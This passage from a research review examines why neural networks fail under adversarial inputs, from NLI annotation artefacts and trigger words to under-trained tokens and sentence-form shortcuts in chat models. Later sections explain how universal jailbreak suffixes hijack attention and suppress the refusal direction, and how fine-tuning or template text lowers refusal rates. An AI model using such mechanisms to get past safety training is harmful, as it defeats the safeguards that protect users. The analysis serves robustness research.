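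Superposition could explain how networks learned from relabelled adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis propose that an adversarial perturbation combines many useful signals that interfere with one another. Suppose a network's directions for "ship" and "sea" overlap because ships and sea occur together in photographs. An attack that makes the network classify a picture of a dog as a ship may then also add a faint trace of sea. A new network that learns to associate this trace with "ship" will do better than chance on real ships. In this example, the perturbation works through interference and is also a non-robust feature.

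The explanation fails if "ship" overlaps with an unrelated concept only because the layer has too few dimensions to give each concept its own direction. Activating the unrelated concept would fool the network, but a new network trained on the altered images would learn nothing about ships, as with an adversarial bug. Superposition could therefore produce both features and bugs, in proportions that depend on how strongly the data determine the overlaps. This makes the superposition explanation hard to refute unless researchers measure the overlaps separately.

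Researchers could test this by repeating the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues. If correlations explain why networks learn from such examples, a network trained on them should do well on ordinary inputs when the classes form a ring and badly when the classes occur independently.

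## Artefacts in text datasets and the transformers trained on them

The artefact explanation is easier to check in text than in images. The patterns in text are mostly words, which anyone can read and count, whereas it is often hard to tell whether a faint pattern in a photograph comes from the object or from the way someone recorded it. Most of the evidence for text comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

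### Guessing the label from half the input

The best-known NLI dataset, SNLI, has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

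A hypothesis can be true of one caption and false of another, so on its own it should reveal little about the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on counts of the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without the premise. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from fiction, telephone calls and other genres, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

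The classifier had learned the crowd workers' habits. Workers often wrote contradictions with words like "nobody" and "no", or by describing someone as asleep, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. Many captions described dogs, so "cat" also became a sign of contradiction. For neutral sentences, workers added a detail or a reason, so "tall" and "because" became signs of neutrality. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The guidelines' example contains "animals" and "outdoors", which probably prompted workers to use those words. The five strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues.

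In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, their network did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, where "Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. In another dataset, where software had swapped words automatically, bad grammar was a clue to the label because swaps that changed the meaning also tended to produce broken sentences. But a model can also succeed without the premise by using knowledge about the world rather than an artefact. In a dataset about the properties of people and things, for example, the network correctly rejected the claim that a campaign was sentient.

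To see whether ordinary NLI models rely on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that their premise-blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Part of this gap would exist without artefacts, since the hard pairs probably include more unusual and mislabelled sentences. The model also did use the premise, since it scored 72.7% on pairs where the blind classifier scored zero. Still, its overall accuracy of 86.5% made it look better at reasoning from one sentence to another than it was.

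### One word that changes the answer

If a model treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, an attacker can simply add the word. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for such triggers automatically. They began by putting "the" in front of every hypothesis. If $e$ is the vector the model uses for the current trigger word and $e'$ the vector for a possible replacement, the replacement changes the loss by approximately

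$$(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_{e}L ,$$

where $L$ is the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants, averaged over a batch of examples. The search keeps the words with the lowest estimates, tries them out and repeats. It uses gradients, as PGD does, but always ends at a real word.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of three models with and without a trigger in front of the hypothesis. The search for triggers used only the first two.

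| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Decomposable attention with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

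The triggers were mostly words strongly associated with the target label in the training data, and "nobody" ranked first for contradiction. Wallace and colleagues then chose words directly from the training statistics. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced the decomposable attention model's accuracy on entailments to between 1.45% and 3.77%. This is stronger evidence than the match between triggers and artefacts, because the dataset alone was enough to predict what would fool the model. It also explains why the triggers transferred to the third model, which had learned from the same sentences.

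Contradictions were harder to attack. The main clue for entailment is that the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and no fixed word can increase the overlap with every premise.

Putting "nobody" in front of a complete sentence makes it ungrammatical rather than false, so the correct answer doesn't change. The words "championship" and "tv" don't negate anything.

Artefacts explain less in other tasks. In SQuAD, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, one trigger made a model answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers from the words that most often surround answers of each type, even the best of these worked only slightly better than inserting the false answer by itself.

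None of the NLI models in the table is a transformer. ESIM reads words in order with a recurrent network, and ELMo uses one to produce its word vectors. Decomposable attention compares the words of the two sentences but lacks a transformer's stacked layers. The only transformer that Wallace and colleagues attacked was GPT-2, an early text generator, and the trigger that worked on it was gibberish with no obvious link to an artefact.

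*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) tested whether two transformers also associate single words with labels. Each model was given one-word inputs, and the 50 words most strongly associated with a label were compared with the 50 least associated. In ALBERT, trained on SNLI, the strongly associated words raised the average probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. In RoBERTa, trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the effect was 2.2 points for entailment. Transformers therefore learn single-word artefacts. But one-word inputs are unnatural, and these averages don't show that adding one word to a full sentence would make a transformer's accuracy collapse.

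*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) describes a word-replacement attack that fools BERT, one of the first widely used transformers. Texts altered to fool one model also fooled others moderately often, and more often in natural language inference than in text classification. Shared artefacts could explain that difference, although the experiment did not test for them.

### BERT and overlapping words

Better evidence about BERT comes from studying word overlap between the two sentences. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is usually labelled "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs with that label and only 261 with another. They suspected that models learn to predict entailment whenever the words overlap, and built a test set called HANS to check. In half of its 30,000 pairs, one of three rules of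 this kind gives the wrong answer, and guessing would give 50% accuracy overall.

| Rule a model might follow | A pair for which the rule is wrong | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A premise entails anything built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 16% |
| A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 4% |
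| A premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the MultiNLI test and at least 95% on the HANS pairs for which the rules give the right answer. When a pair swapped subject and object, as in "the doctor saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the doctor", BERT was wrong every time. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they did about equally well whether or not the rules held (75% and 77%), so they were not following the rules.

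McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the architecture, because other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training set, BERT scored 100% on HANS. Some of this score came from memorising sentence patterns. When, in one run, they left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis but kept passive ones that don't, BERT got every example of the missing kind wrong.

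HANS may also exaggerate the problem. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared it with MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. On the pairs without entailment, BERT scored 12.9% in HANS but 82.5% in MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large, a bigger and better-trained variant, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. The HANS sentences also require models to understand constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive, so a model can answer wrongly without using the overlap rule.

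A failure on HANS is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. Swapping "doctor" and "lawyer" changes the correct answer, but BERT gives the same answer as before. Relying on word overlap can cause both kinds of error, because the model then ignores word order but may react strongly when a synonym replaces a shared word.

### Is "nobody" a non-robust feature?

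Ilyas and colleagues call a predictive feature non-robust if an attack can reverse it. Whether a predictive word is non-robust depends on which edits the attacker is allowed to make.

Suppose half of all hypotheses are contradictions, and "nobody" occurs in 1% of these and in none of the others. Let the feature be the presence of "nobody", scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Its correlation with contradiction is about 0.07. Three kinds of attacker then affect it differently:

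- An attacker who may insert one word can add "nobody" to every hypothesis that isn't a contradiction. The average that was 0.07 becomes about −7, so the feature is useful and extremely non-robust.
- An attacker who may only swap synonyms can turn "nobody" into "no one". The average falls to 0, which removes the evidence without turning it against the correct label.
- An attacker who may edit only the premise cannot touch the feature, which is then perfectly robust.

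"Nobody" is therefore best described as a shortcut that an attacker can insert. It resembles the bold watermark on the horse pictures, which small pixel changes cannot imitate but anyone could copy with a sticker. The NLI results are also limited as evidence about images, because a model can rely too heavily on a complete, legible word without being sensitive to the faint patterns that most attacks on image classifiers use.

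### Is every single-word correlation an artefact?

Gardner and colleagues proposed a much broader definition of an artefact. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should give information about the label. They call a task a competency problem if, for two labels,

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\tfrac12\quad\text{for every word } x_i .$$

"Amazing" usually occurs in positive film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its effect, so a competent reader considers the whole sentence. On this view, a model that relies on the word has learned how often reviewers use it to praise or to criticise a film, rather than how words combine to form meaning.

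They also modelled how such correlations get into data. Imagine a person who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative example, the person rejects the example with probability $r$ and draws again. For every positive example with the word, only $1-r$ negative ones survive, so the share of positive examples becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

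With $r=0.1$, this is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. At a strict threshold of five standard errors, a bias of this size is detectable once the word has occurred about 9,000 times. Using a similar test on SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found far more artefacts than earlier work had, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which weakly indicate "neutral".

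The proposal drew several objections. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argued that a word's correlation with the label is different from its effect on the label. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the verdict unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. If people wrote "was delicious" and "wasn't delicious" equally often, "delicious" would not predict the label, but it would still affect the meaning of every sentence that contained it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task, and that the ones to remove are those between the label and words that don't affect it.

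Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another would change an example's label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would produce the original label. A film title in a review scores low on both. "Not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a good model has to use it but should never rely on it alone. The researchers tested this distinction by erasing information from RoBERTa's internal representations. Erasing whether a hypothesis ended in "!!", an artefact they had planted, did little harm, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the pairs they tested.

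Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing single words would work. They give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word is balanced, appearing once with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and will then wrongly call "not very good" positive. Balancing the pairs too would leave nothing to learn from these phrases, and balancing every combination of words would remove all information from any dataset. They add that models should learn the default assumptions people rely on, such as that a person who receives a gift is happy.

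These objections are convincing against the claim that all single-word correlations are artefacts. "Amazing" predicts praise because of its meaning, not because of how the reviews were collected. Gardner and colleagues themselves accept that a system built only to classify reviews would benefit from using it. "Nobody" is a mixed case, since negation can create a contradiction, but crowd workers used the word so disproportionately in contradictions that models treated it as proof of one.

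An attacker mainly needs the model to treat a word as more sufficient for a label than it is, and the origin of the correlation hardly matters. The decomposable attention model labelled 99.43% of entailed hypotheses as contradictions when "nobody" was added to the front of them. This amounts to a probability of sufficiency close to 1, although the word's true probability is much lower. A model could overrate a word whose meaning is relevant to the label in the same way.

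### Predicting vulnerability from the dataset

If the training data make models fragile, measurements of a dataset should predict how easily attackers can fool a model trained on it. Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation*, tested this with nine text collections, including news, product reviews and banking questions. They drew many training sets of about 900 texts, measured 13 properties of each set, and trained BERT and RoBERTa on them. They ran four attacks that alter words or letters and recorded the average success rate.

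A simple statistical model could predict the attack success rate from the 13 properties, with an average error of about 4.5 percentage points for both transformers on collections it had not seen. The most informative properties included the number of classes, the number of different words, and the distance between classes when another model converts the texts into vectors. Attacks tended to succeed more often on collections with more classes and less often on those with a richer vocabulary. It is unclear whether greater distance between classes goes with more or fewer successful attacks, because one figure links well-separated classes to greater vulnerability while the discussion links widely dispersed texts to greater robustness.

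This is weaker evidence for the artefact account than it may seem. None of the 13 properties measures how strongly single words predict the label. The nine datasets also differ in task, and a model that sorts banking questions into 77 categories has more ways to go wrong than one that only separates praise from complaint. Dang and colleagues took the attacked texts from the same dataset as the training texts, so a property such as length may matter because longer texts give an attacker more words to change. Changing one property of a single dataset, such as its vocabulary, and retraining the model would separate these possibilities.

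### Would removing artefacts stop the attacks?

Researchers who remove artefacts usually want models that work on new data, and they mostly measure this. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) proposes a training method meant to improve results on other NLI datasets. McCoy and colleagues' extra training pairs helped BERT on a separate test with comparisons such as "more nasty than". On the pairs where word overlap is misleading, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

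It is less clear whether such methods also protect against attack. The experiment with "!!" is somewhat encouraging. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on pairs that ended in "!!" but had balanced labels, it did about as well on pairs without the mark as on pairs with it, so adding or deleting the mark would probably not fool it. But the same approach failed for word overlap, where a model trained on balanced pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap.

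But an attacker needs only one artefact that the cleaning missed. Wallace and colleagues found five different words that each reduced accuracy on entailments to below 2%, so removing one would have left four others. Cleaning can also create new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Gardner and colleagues calculate that people editing examples to remove bias should change the label about half the time. Most single-word artefacts disappeared from a set of edited yes-or-no questions, where the typical rate of label changes was 43%, but not from a set of edited film reviews, where every edit changed the label.

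A direct test would be to train the same transformer on the original SNLI and on a balanced version, then run a trigger search and a synonym attack on each resulting model. If artefacts are the main cause, both attacks should be much weaker on the model trained on balanced data. If only the triggers stop working, the sensitivity to synonyms must have another source.

Recent work still relies on fairly small transformers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses ELECTRA, a model from 2020, as its premise-blind classifier. The main model trains in combination with this classifier, so it gains little from learning clues that the classifier already uses. All these transformers learned the task from thousands of examples written by crowd workers. Joshi and colleagues, like Schwartz and Stanovsky, suggested giving a large language model just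 an instruction or a few examples instead. Such a model has less opportunity to learn the habits of SNLI's crowd workers, unless the dataset was part of the web text it trained on.

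## Fragility in pretrained chat models

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a transformer learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, it continues training on far fewer examples to learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chat models are fragile too, and some of the proposed causes exist only in language models, while others closely resemble those proposed for image models.

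### Tokens that training barely touched

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is trained separately from the model, usually on a smaller dataset. Some tokens in its vocabulary may therefore appear very rarely, if at all, in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these under-trained tokens. The model has learned almost nothing about them, and a prompt containing one can produce invented or garbled output.

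Many of these tokens are left over from building longer ones. The usual kind of tokenizer repeatedly merges short tokens into longer ones and keeps the short ones. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for the fragment "TheNitrome", which hardly ever appears without "Fan" after it. Other under-trained tokens stand for single bytes that never occur in valid text.

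Land and Bartolo detect such tokens from the model's weights. Each token has an output vector, which the model uses to score it as the next token. Training pushes the vectors of all tokens that never occur in much the same direction. If $E_i$ is the output vector of token $i$ and $u$ is the average vector of tokens known to be unused, then a small value of

$$C_i=1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

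suggests that token $i$ is under-trained. In models with separate input vectors, a very short input vector is another sign. Land and Bartolo then took the 2% most suspicious tokens and gave the model prompts that would make it repeat almost any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%.

The training data of OLMo v1.7 are public, so the method's measures could be compared with how often each token had occurred in training. The measures tracked this frequency from the rarest tokens to the most common. When the repetition test was run on all 49,575 suitable tokens, 191 failed. Of these, 175 were among the 2% that the measures ranked as most suspect, so testing only that 2% misses few. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary is confirmed by the test as under-trained.

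GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same text collection as its tokenizer and had only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had more than 170. The models differ in other ways too, but the obvious explanation is the mismatch between OLMo's training text and its tokenizer's.

An under-trained token resembles an adversarial bug, because it carries no useful information about any task. It can still affect several models if they share a tokenizer. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", was confirmed as under-trained in both GPT-J and Phi-2, which were developed independently but use GPT-2's tokenizer. But under-trained tokens can't explain why a model changes its answer when someone rearranges ordinary words, and developers can filter them out once they have a list.

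### Sentence form as a clue to the subject

A second possible cause is closer to the annotation artefacts in text datasets, but the misleading clue is a sentence's form rather than a word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence's form by its sequence of parts of speech. In this scheme, "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same form, and a model answered "France" to both.

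To test whether models learn such links, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts. Each kind of fact, such as those about countries or genres, always had its own sentence form. The sentences stated only that two things were associated, so that no word such as "located" would reveal the kind of fact. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy when a fact has the sentence form it had in training, and the second is accuracy when it has the form used for a different kind.

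| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same form | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase, different form | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the form stayed the same, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two things. But random words reduced accuracy to 24% or less, so form alone is not enough and the Paris example is unusual. The larger models handled paraphrases better but relied on form no less.

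The experiment shows that models learn a link between form and subject when the data contain one, but it makes relying on that link look more unreasonable than it is. Because the sentences were deliberately neutral, their form was often the best clue to which fact the question was about. A person who had seen only these examples might also have relied on form.

Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in models that other people had trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of instructions made by inserting examples into fixed templates, which was part of OLMo-2 7B's training data. When the task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, the model's accuracy with synonyms was 85% for templates they classed as familiar and 48% for the others. GPT-4o's figures were 69% and 36%, but the researchers call their results for closed models speculative because they don't know what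 those models were trained on.

These gaps are hard to interpret because of how the templates were sorted. A template counted as familiar for an example if the model had answered that example correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if the model had answered wrongly. Replacing a few words with synonyms often doesn't change whether the answer is correct, so a gap would appear in any model whose answers depend on wording, whatever the reason. A better test would sort the templates by how often they occur in the training data for each task.

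Memorised text may explain part of the apparent sensitivity to sentence form. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that has memorised a prompt does well with its exact wording and badly with every variation. They also tested refusals by adding text to 1,000 harmful requests. The text was typical of a training task that contains no refusals. OLMo-2 7B refused 40% of the requests without the added text, 2.5% with the exact wording from training, and 35.7% with synonyms in the same sentence form. If form were the main cause, the synonyms should have lowered refusals nearly as much as the exact wording did. But antonyms and random words lowered refusals to about 20%, which neither memorisation nor sentence form readily explains.

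### Gibberish that models can read

Ilyas and colleagues argued that image perturbations which look like noise contain useful features. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make a similar claim about text. Starting from a sentence $S$ with its words shuffled and some exclamation marks added, they search for a string $x$ from which several models can recover the original:

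$$\max_x\ \sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S\mid x,t).$$

$P_M(S\mid x,t)$ is the probability that model $M$ produces $S$ given a string $x$ and an instruction $t$, such as a request to translate $x$ into normal language. The search for $x$ uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, as Wallace and colleagues' search for triggers does. The resulting string looks like a mixture of English, other languages and computer code.

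They ran the search on two small models and then tested five others, including GPT-4o. Each model received a passage and answered a question about it in plain English. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The other set was 100 easy maths problems. The table gives average accuracy for the five models.

| Form of the passage | Invented facts | Maths problems |
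|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added characters | 54% | 27% |
| Gibberish found by the search | 80% | 54% |

The gibberish is therefore not specific to the models used to find it. However, the strings keep many words from the original, and models could answer about half the questions on invented facts from shuffled words alone. When Duan and colleagues barred the original words from the search, the results were much worse. They also found that removing tokens from the original sentence changed a model's final internal state more than removing other tokens did. They argue that models ignore the noise and work out how the remaining keywords fit together. That is a form of robustness, which is different from responding to a pattern that people cannot see.

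The search's results scored about 26 points higher than the shuffled text on both tests, perhaps partly because the search puts the words into a more helpful order. There is also some evidence that the gibberish itself contains learnable patterns. After fine-tuning on maths problems written this way, four models averaged 31.8% on new problems of the same kind, compared with 20.6% after fine-tuning on the same problems in normal English.

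Another experiment resembles the work with altered image datasets more closely. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 instructions paired with good answers, turned the instructions into gibberish and left the answers unchanged. They fine-tuned models on these pairs and tested them on MixEval, a collection of ordinary questions.

| Instructions in the fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
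|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Gibberish | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None, only the answers | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Gibberish instructions worked almost as well as normal ones. Leaving the instructions out worked almost as well too for the two smaller models, which suggests that those models learned mostly from the answers. Only the largest model clearly benefited from instructions that it could decipher.

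Nobody appears to have run the decisive version of this experiment on a chat model. In the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, the visible content of each image pointed to the wrong label, so a new network could learn to classify ordinary images correctly only from the invisible pattern. In Duan and colleagues' data, by contrast, the readable keywords agree with the answers. In a comparable test, researchers could add to each positive film review a meaningless string that makes a model classify it as negative, do the reverse for negative reviews, and label every review with the model's wrong classification. If a new model trained on these reviews classified ordinary ones correctly, the strings would contain real evidence about sentiment. Until someone tries this, the claim that chat models rely on non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues rests mainly on analogy.

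### How one suffix can work on many requests

Some attacks on safety training append a short, meaningless suffix to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. The suffix doesn't make the request less harmful, so the model should still refuse. A suffix optimised for one request often works on others, and sometimes on other models. This makes the suffix a trigger, and its transfer needs explaining, just as the transfer of adversarial images does.

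Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) offer one explanation, based on attention, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They examined 1,200 suffixes for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A search on a single request produced each suffix, yet most worked on at least 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

A few fixed formatting tokens stand between the user's text and the model's reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the attack suffix to these tokens, nearly every successful attack failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on later tokens had this effect only occasionally. In failed attacks, they replaced the attention output at the formatting tokens with that from a successful attack on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because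 they changed one part of the computation and left the text unchanged.

They also measured how much of the attention output each part of the prompt supplies. If $y$ is the total output at the last formatting token in some layer and $y_T$ is the part that comes from the tokens in $T$, their measure is

$$D_T=\frac{y_T\cdot y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

The values for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. The suffixes' values were more than 1.5 times those of other kinds of added text, including attacks written by hand, while the request's own contribution nearly disappeared in some layers. Suffixes with higher values also worked on more requests. Suppressing the effect at least halved the attacks' success and barely harmed the model's ordinary performance.

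Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at directions in activation space instead. Earlier researchers had found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction,

$$v=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}},$$

the difference between its average activation vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and measured how far each suffix moved the activation vector $a$ against this direction:

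$$\text{push}=a_{\text{request}}\cdot v-a_{\text{request+suffix}}\cdot v .$$

Suffixes that pushed more strongly away from the refusal direction transferred to more requests, and requests that barely activated that direction without a suffix were easier to attack. Shifts perpendicular to the direction had less effect, and the size of that effect varied between models. Similarity of meaning between two requests hardly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other, explaining less than 5% of the variation in every model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

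These findings fit the idea that many different requests depend on the same internal direction, so one shift can affect them all. Frei and colleagues proved something similar for small networks trained on clustered data, where a single vector changes the answer for nearly every input. Transfer between models is less regular. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which is more easily fooled, than suffixes made for Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

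Both accounts describe how a suffix works, but not why training leaves models open to it. Saying that a suffix pushes activations against the refusal direction also comes close to restating that it succeeds, because that direction is defined by its link to harmful requests and controls whether the model refuses. This leaves unexplained why a string of unrelated tokens moves activations so far along it. One reason may be interference between overlapping concepts. Another may be that trained attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, which Varre and colleagues proved in a simplified model. Neither suffix study tests these ideas.

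### What fine-tuning adds

Refusals come from fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning can presumably weaken them. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) asked which properties of the data cause this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and ran three automated attacks on each resulting model. On average, the attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time against the original model. This rose to between 20.0% and 21.7% after fine-tuning on general instructions, engineering, law or cybersecurity, and to 42.5% and 61.7% after fine-tuning on the two sets of harmful examples. Scores on general knowledge and maths hardly changed.

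The increases after ordinary fine-tuning may be due to chance. All the success rates are multiples of 1.25 points, as they would be in a test with 80 requests. If the test did use 80 requests, fine-tuning on the legal data made one, two or four more of them succeed, depending on the attack. With two other models and a single attack, the increases from ordinary data were between 0 and 1.2 points.

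Harmful data had a large effect in all three models, but this may have little to do with adversarial fragility, because a model that has learned to answer harmful requests may comply without any attack.

Pandey and colleagues also looked for dataset properties that correlated with the attacks' success rate. Longer answers and more toxic language had correlations of about 0.7 with it, and a more varied vocabulary in the answers had one of −0.71. They report these correlations as highly significant, but the reported significance matches 18 data points, which suggests that they counted each of the six datasets three times, once per attack. With six data points, a correlation of 0.71 would arise by chance about one time in nine. The two harmful datasets are also the toxic ones, so toxicity may only indicate which datasets are harmful. In a further analysis, they attribute most of the effect of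 toxic prompts to larger changes in the model's internal representations during training, but this analysis uses the same six datasets.

### Errors without an attacker

Chat models can also change their answers when nobody is trying to fool them. Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied details such as spacing and punctuation in prompts that contained a few worked examples (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). The accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

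Irrelevant text can also mislead newer models that reason step by step before answering. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) describes short additions to maths problems, such as a remark about how much cats sleep, that don't affect the solution. An automated search found these additions by testing a cheaper model, and they made stronger reasoning models several times as likely to answer wrongly. Unlike a typical adversarial suffix, the additions are readable. A plausible cause is that textbook and exam problems rarely contain irrelevant sentences, so models learn to use everything they receive. This would be an artefact of how people write problems, but confirming it would require training models on problems with irrelevant sentences added.

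The leading models of late 2026 are much steadier. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as what colour certain letters in a neon sign are or how many mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, while one of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

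The fall from about 97% to 86% does not by itself show that the best models are sensitive to small changes in a question. A model that makes random slips on 3% of questions would get four in a row right 88.5% of the time, and sixteen in a row only 61%. Separating sensitivity from random slips would require comparing how much answers vary between repeats of the same question with how much they vary between its variants.

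The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Most of the remaining errors therefore have more to do with how models process images than with odd tokens or misleading sentence forms.

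### Does size help?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested several families of models on several classification tasks and found that, without training aimed specifically at robustness, larger models were not consistently more robust. If fragility came mainly from a lack of capacity, as the law of robustness and the superposition account suggest in different ways, larger models should have been harder to fool.

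The evidence on individual causes is just as mixed. Shaib and colleagues' largest model lost 54 points when a fact appeared in the wrong sentence form, and their smallest lost 51. Land and Bartolo confirmed fewer under-trained tokens in the larger Gemma model (800 at 7 billion parameters, against 3,161 at 2 billion) but more in the larger Llama 2 model (32 at 70 billion, against 20 at 7 billion). Size alone therefore doesn't remove either weakness. These results don't refute the capacity accounts, because a larger model usually also learns more concepts from more text, and may be just as crowded as a smaller one.

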